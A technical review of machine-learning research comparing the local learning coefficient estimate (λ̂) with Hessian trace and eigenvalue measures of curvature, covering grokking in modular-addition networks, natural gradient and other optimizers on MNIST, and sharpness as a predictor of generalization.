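| Period | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | λ̂ | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Saturates almost at once | Stays low | Rises to a peak | Rises to a peak |
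| Generalization | Stays saturated | Rises sharply | Falls | Falls |
| After generalization | Saturated | Saturated | Falls further, then levels off | Rises |

The Hessian trace and λ̂ both peak before validation accuracy rises sharply, so either could serve equally well as an early sign of generalization in this network. They diverge only after accuracy has saturated. The regression transformer in the previous section showed a similar pattern late in training, with λ̂ falling while curvature rose and the loss barely changed.

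Averaging over seeds may make the early agreement look closer than it is. If networks generalize at different times, averaging broadens the curves, and two peaks that are separate in each run can merge. Aligning the runs at the point where validation accuracy crosses 50% would show whether the peaks coincide in individual networks. Cullen and colleagues also computed λ̂ curves for other values of p, width, learning rate and weight decay, but describe the trace comparison only for the main setup.

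They also varied the learning rate and measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. Higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower peak in λ̂. This fits their idea that fast learning steers the network away from complex memorizing solutions, but the peak may also be lower because the network spends less time memorizing, which gives λ̂ less time to rise. They present the connection as an interpretation and don't derive it from training dynamics.

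### The effect of short chains

Some of the early agreement between λ̂ and the trace may come from the sampler. As shown earlier, short chains make λ̂ roughly proportional to the trace in a quadratic basin, and the chains here were short. Cullen and colleagues ran three chains with 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws each, using nβ = 30, γ = 5 and a step size of 0.0001. Their software came from the research group Timaeus, whose documentation, *devinterp.optim package*, describes a sampler with a constant step size and a pull towards the starting weights, as the finite-chain formula assumes.

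The table applies that formula to these published settings, assuming one step per draw and a checkpoint at the bottom of a quadratic basin. The resulting numbers don't appear in Cullen and colleagues' paper.

| Curvature h | Contribution to λ̂ from 700-step chains | Contribution from an infinitely long chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.188 |
| 0.7 | 0.246 | 0.404 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 0.474 |
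| 10 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

A direction makes half its maximum contribution to λ̂ when its curvature is about 0.7. With an infinitely long chain, that point would be γ/(nβ), about 0.17, so the finite run length raises the effective cutoff fourfold. Directions with curvature well below 0.7 contribute almost in proportion to their curvature. If nearly all of the Hessian's curvature lay in those directions, λ̂ would be about half the trace at every checkpoint, and the two curves would rise and fall together whatever the network was doing. Dividing the published λ̂ curve by the published trace curve would be a quick check. A constant ratio near 0.5 up to the end of grokking would suggest that λ̂ had added no information beyond the trace up to that point.

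This conclusion depends heavily on how the loss is scaled. The half-count point is 0.7 if the sampler's loss is half the squared error, summed over the 53 outputs and averaged over the examples. Many software packages also average over the outputs and omit the factor of one half. With that loss, the half-count point would be about 19 on the original curvature scale, and λ̂ would be even closer to the trace. If the original loss were instead summed over a batch of 128 examples, the half-count point would drop to about 0.005, and many more directions might count fully.

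*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) also trained modular-addition networks with p = 53 on 40% of the pairs and estimated λ̂ with γ = 5. But it used a step size of 0.003, 30 times larger than Cullen and colleagues', for 500 steps. That is long enough for the chains to spread out fully along even the flattest directions, so the pull sets the cutoff. Running Cullen and colleagues' checkpoints through a sampler with this step size would show how much of the early agreement remains. With nβ = 30, the chains would diverge if any curvature exceeded about 44, so the step size might have to be somewhat smaller.

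Lakkapragada's other experiments show how a cutoff can lower the estimates while preserving the shape of a scaling law. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a layer of r units, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fit to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², about 13% lower throughout. Estimates for polynomials fitted to 500 points were also lower than half the degree, and lowest when the inputs lay between −0.5 and 0.5. A likely reason is that high powers of small numbers are tiny (0.5²⁰ is about one millionth), so the loss has almost no curvature along their coefficients and the sampler misses them. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval, but two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so exact degeneracy isn't the reason at degrees below 500.

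### A simpler network with sharper directions

Cullen and colleagues attribute the late divergence to two simultaneous changes that leave the network's predictions the same. Once accuracy has saturated, further training under weight decay simplifies the network's internal representation, which lowers λ̂, and sharpens the directions that still matter, which raises the trace.

As in the regression transformer example, λ̂ can fall while the trace rises if fewer curved directions remain and some of them get steeper. This can happen even with short chains, because directions far above the cutoff already contribute their maximum to λ̂.

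The trace can also rise without any change to the function, as it does along the curve of solutions of (w₁w₂ − 1)². Under the scaling symmetry of a hidden unit, the curvature from its outgoing weights grows as α⁴ at a zero-loss minimum, and the curvature from its incoming weights shrinks as 1/α². If each contributes 10 to the trace, setting α = 1.5 raises their sum from 20 to about 55. Weight decay causes this kind of change because it pushes units along the scaling symmetry toward the point where their squared incoming weights sum to twice their squared outgoing weights.

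One could test this by rescaling every hidden unit to that balance at each checkpoint and recomputing the trace. If the late rise disappeared, it would have come from how the network divides its weights between layers. Otherwise, the sharpening would be a property of the solution that rescaling can't remove.

Weight decay may also have been too weak to cause either effect. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.00001, plain gradient descent shrinks the weights by one part in a billion per step, or about 0.1% over 100,000 epochs of nine batches each. An optimizer such as Adam, which enlarges small gradients, could move the weights much more if the penalty is part of the gradient. Rerunning the late part of training from a saved checkpoint without weight decay would show whether it's responsible.

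The claim about a simpler representation needs evidence that doesn't come from the sampler. Cullen and colleagues' theory suggests counting the distinct hidden units still in use. If that count fell along with λ̂ after accuracy had saturated, the network would be getting simpler in the sense their formula describes. Eigenvalues from the Lanczos algorithm would also show whether the trace had become concentrated in fewer directions.

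### λ̂ and test loss in earlier experiments

Before Cullen and colleagues, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) reported in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* that λ̂ follows generalization in this task. In their hackathon project, λ̂ computed only from training data closely tracked validation loss during training. To keep chains from sliding to a lower loss, they let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient at the checkpoint.

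λ̂ less clearly marks the start of generalization in their runs. A reader of the post pointed out that test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, while λ̂ showed no obvious turn at that point. λ̂ did begin to rise faster, but the falling training loss alone could explain that. These networks also generalized early in training, without much of the long delay between memorization and generalization seen in other setups.

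Their results for fully trained networks are stronger. λ̂ grew almost linearly with p in networks that had learned modular addition, but roughly as p² in networks with the same architecture that had to memorize a random table. In the memorizing networks, λ̂ was almost exactly the number of memorized examples plus a constant up to p = 25. λ̂ therefore distinguished networks that had learned a rule from those that had memorized a table of the same size, even though both had nearly zero training loss.

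Panickssery and Vaintrob found that estimates were only slightly higher in wider networks and grew less than proportionally with width, and they think the true λ should scale this way. Cullen and colleagues found that estimates grew in proportion to width. The two sets of experiments used different architectures, training and sampler settings, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they can't both hold for modular-addition networks in general.

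Trained networks often contain several circuits that each solve the task using a different frequency. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that, at the largest p they tried, networks with four to seven circuits had learning-coefficient estimates within about 10% of each other. They argue that counting Hessian eigenvalues would give either zero or a number proportional to the number of circuits, depending on how one treats a direction that damages one circuit and leaves the others working. This is a good argument for measuring the rank in these networks, but they report no eigenvalue counts.

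Other measures also rise during memorization and fall with generalization. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* reports this pattern for a measure of how far a network's weights can be compressed within some error tolerance. In small grokking networks, even the weight norm can follow nearly the same curve as λ̂. A match with test loss in this task is therefore weak evidence that λ̂ is better than simpler quantities. Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer is more informative, because λ̂ fell in some late stages while the weight norm rose.

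Using λ̂ to predict when a network will grok is a separate problem, because singular learning theory ranks basins as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset as training continues. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to test an idea from chemistry, that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Among the 168 networks that grokked, the relation had the expected direction but explained little of the variation in waiting time. In a side experiment on a different task, a wide memorizing network had a lower λ̂ than a compact network that generalized, so the ranking of memorizing and generalizing solutions doesn't carry over from one architecture to another.

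### Flat networks that never generalize

If low curvature helped cause grokking, training that favors flat regions should bring it about. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tests this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favors weights where the loss is low both at that point and in the surrounding neighborhood.

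Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using 30% of the pairs for training. The conditions were no regularization, weight decay, SAM, and SAM with weight decay. Each condition had five seeds, and the SAM conditions covered nine values of ρ. A run counted as grokked once training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%. The table gives the top Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training, averaged over three seeds, with ρ = 0.5 for SAM.

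| Network | No regularization | SAM | Weight decay | SAM and weight decay | Speed-up from adding SAM to weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, p = 113 | 0.0021 | 0.00003 | 0.055 | 1.3 | 2.9 times |
| One layer, p = 97 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 2.8 times |
| Two layers, p = 113 | 7.0 | 0.0009 | 59,100 | 6.0 | 1.7 times |
| Two layers, p = 97 | 4.1 | 0.0010 | 23,300 | 5.3 | 1.6 times |

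SAM alone gave the flattest networks in every row, but none of its 180 runs grokked, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay, alone or combined with SAM, did. A low top eigenvalue is therefore not sufficient for generalization here. Adding SAM to weight decay made networks grok up to four times sooner, measured in epochs, though each SAM step needs a second gradient computation. Harwani concludes that weight decay selects the generalizing solution and that seeking flatness only helps the network reach it faster.

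The eigenvalues support the claim about selection better than the claim about speed. In the one-layer networks, adding SAM to weight decay made grokking almost three times faster, yet the final networks were 7 to 24 times sharper than with weight decay alone. In the two-layer networks, those trained with SAM were thousands of times flatter, but the comparison is doubtful. Nine of the ten runs with weight decay alone had reached 99% accuracy, but average validation accuracy at the end was only 0.88 and 0.82. Some runs had evidently lost accuracy again, which may explain their huge final eigenvalues. Measuring curvature at the transition would be a better test than measuring it at the end.

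These transformers used cross-entropy loss, which also favors low curvature in the networks that memorize. The loss becomes very flat once a network is almost certain of every training answer. Without weight decay, a network can keep growing more certain by enlarging its outputs, so its top eigenvalue can shrink towards zero without its answers changing. Harwani raises the same objection to relative flatness, a measure that Han and colleagues used in 2025 to argue that flatness is necessary for generalization. Cullen and colleagues' squared-error loss doesn't have this problem.

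Harwani also makes the comparison exact with two hand-constructed solutions. The inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each of the n training examples. The simplest generalizing network has four units, one for each combination of the first two values. If the units in both networks have the same scale r, both Hessians have trace r² + (d + 1)/r², so the trace doesn't distinguish the solutions. The generalizing network has much smaller total weights when n is large.

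The other measures distinguish the two solutions. The rank and λ below are new calculations for Harwani's construction, with d = 10, r = 1 and 500 training examples spread evenly over the possible strings. Near each solution, the minima form a smooth surface, so λ is half the rank.

| Solution | Hessian trace | Top eigenvalue | Hessian rank | λ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
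| Memorizing | 12 | 0.024 | 500 | 250 | 46,000 |
| Generalizing | 12 | about 1 | 36 | 18 | 16 |

The memorizing network has to satisfy a separate condition for every example. In the generalizing network, each unit has only nine conditions: it must give the right value and not depend on any of the other eight inputs. The same total curvature is therefore concentrated in far fewer directions, so the generalizing solution has a top eigenvalue about 40 times higher and a λ about 14 times lower than the memorizing one. This is how a network can be simpler and still have sharper directions, as Cullen and colleagues describe for the late phase. The exact Hessian rank reflects this simplicity just as well as λ does.

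The same numbers complicate Harwani's explanation of why SAM speeds up grokking. The explanation relies on a range of scales where the memorizing solution is stable under ordinary gradient descent but too sharp to be stable under SAM. At the same scale, the generalizing solution is even sharper, so training with SAM would leave it too. The explanation can work only if the generalizing network settles at a different scale, where its top eigenvalue is lower.

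## Natural gradient against stochastic gradient descent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Harwani compared training methods by top Hessian eigenvalue and did not estimate λ̂. Saghir and colleagues (2024) estimated both λ̂ and the Hessian trace for image classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and natural gradient descent. Both measures were higher under natural gradient descent, and Saghir and colleagues conclude that it finds less degenerate solutions. During training, however, λ̂ levelled off while the trace kept falling.

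### How natural gradient descent changes the step

SGD moves the weights w against the gradient g, multiplied by a learning rate η. Natural gradient descent first divides the gradient by a smoothed Fisher matrix:

w ← w − η (F + κI)⁻¹ g.

The Fisher matrix F describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. It is close to the Hessian for a classifier that fits well. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F, which shortens the steps along sensitive directions and lengthens them along insensitive ones. On the loss ½(100x² + y²), one step of SGD with η = 0.01 brings x to zero but reduces y by only 1%. One step of natural gradient descent without smoothing, with the same η, reduces both by 1%.

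The smoothing constant κ prevents division by numbers near zero. If κ is far larger than every eigenvalue of F, the method becomes SGD with learning rate η/κ. For a quadratic loss whose Hessian equals F, each step shrinks the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature h by the fraction ηh/(h + κ). This fraction is η times the direction's term in a soft rank with cutoff κ, so the parameters hardly move along directions with curvature well below κ.

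Saghir and colleagues make κ proportional to a constant α, with a minimum set by a second constant ε. *Parallel training of DNNs with Natural Gradient and Parameter Averaging* (2014) gives a similar smoothing formula, with κ equal to α times the average eigenvalue, and recommends α = 4 for speech-recognition networks. At that value, for equal gradients, the step in an almost flat direction is only 1.25 times as long as in a direction of average curvature. Saghir and colleagues mostly used α = 0.01 or 0.1. By the same formula, the ratios would be 101 and 11, so their optimizer was very different from SGD.

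### Results on the two image datasets

They trained fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits. They varied the number and width of the hidden layers. At every epoch they estimated the learning coefficient (λ̂) with the Timaeus software and the Hessian trace with PyHessian.

| Comparison | λ̂ | Hessian trace |
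|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient against SGD | Higher under natural gradient | Higher under natural gradient |
| Later epochs of both runs | Levels off | Keeps falling |
| Less smoothing | Rises | Not reported |
| Switch from SGD to natural gradient | Often rises | Not reported |
| Overfitting on Fashion-MNIST | Rises under both optimizers | Rises under both optimizers |

Random error in the trace is too small to matter here. Saghir and colleagues used 10,000 random vectors, which keeps the standard error below 1.5% of the trace at a minimum of the loss. The evidence for λ̂ is harder to judge. A figure caption gives the "highest t-value" for the difference between the optimizers as 1.9^−31, which can't be right as printed, since a t-value that close to zero would mean no difference. It may be a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹.

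In the smoothing sweep, lowering either α or ε raised λ̂ under natural gradient descent, as one would expect if dividing by the Fisher matrix causes the difference. But less smoothing also means longer steps, unless the implementation rescales its updates. *Parallel training of DNNs with Natural Gradient and Parameter Averaging* describes a rescaling that keeps updates about as large as SGD's, because the weights tended to diverge without it. A sweep of α at constant update length would separate the two effects.

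The switching experiment gives better evidence because both optimizers start from the same weights. Saghir and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units by SGD until the loss had dropped sharply and λ̂ had stabilized. They made two copies, then continued one with SGD and trained the other with natural gradient descent. λ̂ often rose under natural gradient descent, while it stayed steady or rose more slowly under SGD. When λ̂ rose little under natural gradient descent, a higher learning rate made it rise faster and level off higher.

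Saghir and colleagues also increased SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 after the split, to check that larger steps alone don't raise λ̂. λ̂ did not rise, but training and validation loss fell sharply, so the network had been far from a minimum at the split. On Fashion-MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.01 for both optimizers, the size of the natural-gradient updates changed little after the switch while λ̂ climbed steadily. They infer that natural gradient descent steers the network away from degenerate minima and does not just jump out of them.

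The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which has a singular point at the origin, makes this plausible. At (0.1, 0.1), a small SGD step changes the product w₁w₂ in proportion to w₁² + w₂² = 0.02. Natural gradient descent divides this change by 0.02 + κ, so for small κ it leaves the region about 50 times faster. But every solution on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has λ = ½, so escaping a singular point faster doesn't by itself lead to a less degenerate solution.

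They plot λ̂, validation loss and update size after the switch, but not the Hessian trace. If the trace jumped along with λ̂, a general increase in curvature could explain the jump in λ̂. If the trace stayed constant, the rise in λ̂ would be stronger evidence that more directions had become curved.

### Whether the solutions are less degenerate

Saghir and colleagues compare the optimizers epoch by epoch and do not describe matching their training losses. This matters because natural gradient descent can learn low-curvature directions much sooner. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, SGD with η = 0.01 needs about 10,000 steps, or 21 epochs of MNIST in batches of 128, to reduce the error by 63%. Natural gradient descent with κ much smaller than 0.01 needs about 100 steps.

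At the same epoch, one optimizer may be further along in training than the other and so closer to overfitting. Saghir and colleagues found that both λ̂ and the trace rise during overfitting, so this alone could make the two optimizers differ in both measures. Cross-entropy's curvature also falls as predictions become more certain, which further complicates the comparison. For a single yes-or-no output, moving the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.99 divides the curvature with respect to the output by about nine. Comparing checkpoints at equal training loss would remove much of this ambiguity, and the switching experiment could use the same control.

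The sampler is another weak point. When Saghir and colleagues describe the estimator, they give no step size, chain length or value of γ, and no convergence check for each optimizer. They also give the typical inverse temperature β as log n, whereas Lau and colleagues use 1/log n. This is probably a slip, but if the experiments used log n, the cutoff γ/(nβ) for 60,000 images would be about 121 times smaller than with 1/log n.

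Lau and colleagues hold the sampler's settings fixed within each set of experiments because estimates made with different settings are not comparable. They choose the settings in one calibration run and discard the rare later chains that diverge or give negative estimates. Fixed settings can still bias the comparison between optimizers. With nβ = 5,450 and a sampler step size of 0.00001, the finite-step formula for a quadratic bowl implies that a direction with curvature 20 contributes 0.69 and one with curvature 60 contributes 2.7, when both should contribute ½. A step size that works for networks trained with SGD could therefore inflate λ̂ in sharper networks without any sign of divergence.

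Even with a perfect sampler, doubling every curvature would raise both λ̂ and the trace without changing the true λ. Both of Saghir and colleagues' measures could therefore be higher for a network that is steeper but no more complex.

Natural gradient descent may end in sharper places than SGD at the same learning rate, whether or not those places are less degenerate. In a direction with curvature h, each SGD step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the weights move away from the minimum if h exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.01, SGD can't settle where any curvature is above 200. Natural gradient descent divides the step by the curvature, which removes this limit. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) makes the same distinction between SGD, which is governed by the ordinary Hessian, and Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of its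 gradient size and is governed by a Hessian rescaled by those divisors.

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, show how the trace can mislead in a comparison of this kind. Earlier work had shown that SGD drifts towards solutions with a low Hessian trace when the labels contain fresh random noise. Li and colleagues prove that, with the same noise, Adam instead minimizes the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Suppose one solution has a diagonal Hessian with a single non-zero entry, 9, and another has a diagonal Hessian with four non-zero entries, each equal to 1. The traces are 9 and 4, so SGD tends towards the second solution. The sums of square roots are 3 and 4, so Adam tends towards the first, which has the higher trace but the lower rank. In sparse linear regression with a simple type of linear network, they find that Adam therefore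 reaches sparser solutions that generalize better.

A quick check would be to rescale each ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights to a standard balance before measuring. This removes one source of differences in curvature without changing the network's function or its true λ. Lau and colleagues found that λ̂ stayed constant under such rescaling of two layers, by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, but they had adjusted the sampler's steps by hand to match the known factor. Without that adjustment, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps. The result shows that a suitable sampler can give estimates that don't depend on layer scales, but it's still unclear how far this holds for the standard sampler on networks trained with two different optimizers.

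### Agreement between optimizers and over time

λ̂ and the trace can agree on which of two optimizers gives the more complex network and still disagree about how either network changes. The first kind of agreement is a single yes-or-no result, which two unrelated measures would produce half the time. Repeating the comparison at several network widths makes chance less likely but doesn't exclude a common cause, such as higher curvature in every network from one optimizer. Agreement over time is more demanding, because the two curves have to rise, fall and level off together.

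Saghir and colleagues found the first kind but not the second. This is consistent with the quadratic formula, because directions far above the cutoff can become less sharp for many epochs while λ̂ stays level. In late grokking, the trace rose while λ̂ fell, so the two measures don't always differ in the same way.

The same distinction affects the link between curvature and the generalization gap. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares SGD, Adam and Muon at fixed learning rates. Within each optimizer, sharper networks tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49. The correlations were higher, at 0.45 to 0.69, for adaptive sharpness, which accounts for the size of each weight. Across optimizers, sharpness varied a great deal without a matching change in the gap.

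The optimizers' ranking by adaptive sharpness depended on the learning-rate schedule. At a fixed learning rate, Muon's adaptive sharpness averaged 0.82, against 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam. With a schedule, Muon's was the highest at 0.71, against 0.32 for SGD and 0.56 for Adam. Saghir and colleagues' ranking of natural gradient and SGD might also change with a schedule. A sweep of learning rates for both optimizers would test that.

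### Other optimizers

Rescaling the gradient may not make solutions less degenerate with every optimizer. In Shirodkar's modular-addition transformers, Muon, which evens out its updates across directions, gave both a lower λ̂ and a lower soft rank than SGD. As on MNIST, λ̂ and a curvature measure agreed on the order, but the order was reversed. The task, architecture and curvature measure all differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to Muon alone.

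Adam also gave a lower λ̂ than SGD in the MNIST experiments of *Almost Bayesian*, which varied the training settings of a fully connected network. The mean final λ̂ was 3.1 under Adam and 12.5 under SGD, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 11.8. Mean test accuracy was 90.4% under Adam and 94.1% under SGD, so λ̂ may have been lower under Adam partly because those networks had learned less.

λ̂ correlated strongly with how far the weights had travelled under SGD but not under Adam. *Almost Bayesian* suggests that the LLC measures distances in the same way as SGD, whereas Adam in effect changes how distance is measured. This can't be true of the exact λ, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It could be true of λ̂, because the sampler's noise and its pull towards the checkpoint treat all raw weights alike.

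The chains in these experiments were also short, with 400 steps of size 0.00001, γ = 100 and no burn-in. If nβ was set from the 5,000 training images, it is about 590. For a quadratic loss, the effective curvature cutoff is then 0.8, nearly five times the cutoff for an infinitely long chain. As with the short chains in the grokking study, comparing Adam with SGD here may largely amount to comparing Hessian traces.

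Low curvature does not guarantee a better network either. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) computed the trace and the 50 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian for a ResNet-18 after 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the trace and eigenvalues were very low, but test accuracy was about 4% below that of the other methods. The paper attributes this to the separate weight decay and reports similar results after adding it to other optimizers.

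For methods that seek flat regions, λ̂ and Hessian statistics come from different experiments. Harwani measured the top Hessian eigenvalue under sharpness-aware minimization. Lau and colleagues computed λ̂ under entropy-SGD, which seeks weights with a low local free energy. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD. The estimates were all on the order of 1,000 and varied little between runs, and entropy-SGD gave lower values than SGD.

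They had predicted this, since local free energy increases with λ when the training loss is the same. But finite-sample free energy also depends on curvature. In a quadratic bowl, reducing the curvatures lowers it even if λ stays the same. The sampler had the same step size, chain length and γ as the one in *Almost Bayesian*, so smaller curvatures would have lowered λ̂ as well. Computing half the soft rank at the sampler's cutoff for the same 160 networks would show how much of the difference curvature can explain.

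## Image classifiers and model pools: which measure predicts test error

To predict test error, a measure must rank separately trained networks correctly using only the training data. Lau and colleagues collected some evidence on whether λ̂ can do this by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. λ̂ fell and test accuracy rose when they raised the learning rate, used smaller batches or increased momentum, the share of each update that SGD carries over into the next.

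### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in ResNet18

Lau and colleagues changed one setting at a time and trained five networks with different random seeds at each value.

| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training runs | λ̂ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5, from 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 25 | Falls as the rate rises | Rises |
| Batch size | 7, from 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 35 | Falls as batches shrink | Rises |
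| Momentum | 10, from 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 50 | Falls as momentum rises | Rises |

Lau and colleagues show the accuracies as curves and give no correlation coefficient. In most runs the training loss reached zero, so it couldn't distinguish the networks, but λ̂ still did. The learning-rate and batch-size results were very similar when they repeated those runs with a momentum of 0.9. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they claim only that the LLC gives insight into how training heuristics "might influence" a network's effective complexity.

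The three sweeps are not independent tests. Raising the learning rate and shrinking the batch both make SGD's path noisier, and a momentum of 0.9 makes the steps ten times as long under a steady gradient. One underlying factor could therefore explain all three results, and any quantity that varies with it would have predicted accuracy here.

In the batch-size sweep, every network trained for 100,000 steps, which is 32 passes through the data at batch size 16 and 2,048 passes at batch size 1,024. λ̂ rose during overfitting in Saghir and colleagues' experiments, so some of the difference between batch sizes may come from the extra passes.

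The chains were also short. The learning-rate sweep used 3,000 steps of size 0.0000002 and kept the last tenth. If nβ was set from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it is about 4,600. With γ = 1 and an infinitely long chain, a direction in a quadratic basin would then make half its full contribution at a curvature of 0.0002. For the chains in the sweep, the finite-chain formula puts that curvature at about 0.26, over a thousand times higher. A fall in λ̂ could therefore mean that the network's curved directions are flatter rather than fewer.

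Lau and colleagues also varied an explicit penalty on large weights, and λ̂ fell as the penalty grew. The sampler used the loss without the penalty. This loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the point where loss plus penalty is lowest, and that gradient lowers λ̂. At the settings they used for this sweep, a gradient of length 0.1 would lower it by about 10. A stronger penalty can increase the gradient, so λ̂ could fall even if the basin's shape stayed the same.

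### The top eigenvalue and trace under the same changes

Lau and colleagues report no Hessian statistics for these networks, so any comparison has to rely on other experiments. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note that under full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the top eigenvalue often stays near the stability threshold 2/η. Across Lau and colleagues' learning rates, that threshold falls from 400 to 10 as η increases. SGD doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the top eigenvalue probably fell along with λ̂.

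The top eigenvalue probably fell with smaller batches too. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) credits Keskar and colleagues (2016) with showing that the poorer performance of large-batch SGD is associated with sharper minima. The evidence for the trace is less direct. SGD with fresh label noise drifts towards a low Hessian trace, which suggests that noisier training also lowers it in ordinary networks.

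Raising momentum could move the top eigenvalue and λ̂ in opposite directions. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with momentum μ and learning rate η stays stable up to a curvature of 2(1 + μ)/η. At the learning rate of 0.05 used in that sweep, raising the momentum from 0 to 0.9 raises this threshold from 40 to 76. If the top eigenvalue followed the threshold, it would have risen while λ̂ fell. But momentum also amplifies gradient noise, which may push training towards flatter regions, so only measuring the top eigenvalue on the same 50 networks would show whether it rose or fell.

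### Hessian statistics as predictors

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues that found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization over a large set of classifiers of small images. They add that Dziugaite and colleagues criticized the study's protocol that same year because it could hide cases in which a measure fails. In 2022, Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton argued that the top eigenvalue does not always predict generalization, even for networks trained by standard methods.

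The failures may have occurred because the trace and top eigenvalue are sensitive to rescaling. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore tested adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small perturbations, the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of H_ii w_i², where H_ii is the Hessian's diagonal entry for weight w_i. For the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², this sum is 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the trace is about 50 times larger at the second point.

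This correction did not produce a reliable predictor. One test used 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet with different data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Without normalization of the networks' outputs, worst-case adaptive sharpness had a negative rank correlation with test error, meaning the flattest networks tended to have the largest errors. When the outputs were normalized first, the correlation was close to zero. Sharpness then separated networks trained with dropout or a related method from the rest, but those groups didn't differ consistently in test error.

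Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness mostly tracks training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or harm generalization depending on the task. The true λ, like their sharpness measure, doesn't change under rescaling, but this invariance doesn't guarantee that λ̂ predicts test error well.

### How a training setting can produce the correlation

Many of these studies use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose accuracy in Lau and colleagues' learning-rate sweep rose at every step, with no overlap between rates. A measure that ranked the five rates correctly but ordered the five networks at each rate randomly would still have an average τ of 0.83 with accuracy, even though it would contain no information beyond the learning rate, which the experimenter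 already knows.

Tuci and colleagues address this by also computing τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, as Jiang and colleagues did. They trained networks with 12,960 parameters on MNIST digits at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The largest growth factor of a gradient step, which is closely related to the top eigenvalue, had a weak negative correlation with the generalization gap. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the top eigenvalue was an unreliable predictor, and under the AdamW optimizer it had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss.

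Their alternative, the sharpness dimension, uses the whole Hessian spectrum. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement along a direction with curvature h by |1 − ηh|. The dimension is the number of these factors, taken from the largest down, whose logarithms can be added before the total turns negative, plus a fraction for the next one. In the small MNIST networks, this measure had the highest correlation with the gap.

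In MNIST networks with 278,800 parameters, an approximate version had the highest τ over the whole grid. But when Tuci and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size separately, it performed about as well as several measures based on the path of the weights. Its formula contains the learning rate η, which may explain part of its advantage over the whole grid.

A good result for the sharpness dimension may not carry over to the learning coefficient, because flat directions affect the two differently. A flat direction has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it adds to the sharpness dimension. With η = 0.1, a minimum with curvatures 22, 5, 0 and 0 has a sharpness dimension of 3.26. Replacing the zeros with ones lowers it to 2.73, while the Hessian rank rises from 2 to 4. If the original flat directions have exactly constant loss, λ rises from 1 to 2, so the two measures give opposite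 rankings of which minimum is simpler.

### A model pool where sharper networks generalize better

In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (September 2026), Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues tested Hessian statistics outside image classification. They trained pools of 48 fully connected networks to predict properties of molecules, proteins and drugs, varying the learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth within each pool. They repeated each experiment with 20 or 30 newly drawn pools.

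For three tasks they computed both the trace and the top eigenvalue. The table gives rank correlations with the generalization gap after they removed the effects of learning rate, width and depth. The Caco2 task concerns how easily molecules cross a layer of cells, Lipophilicity concerns how readily they dissolve in fat, and Hydrophobic Core concerns how well variants of a protein work. The weight norm is the length of the vector of all the weights.

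| Measure | Caco2 | Lipophilicity | Hydrophobic Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Trace | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.52 |
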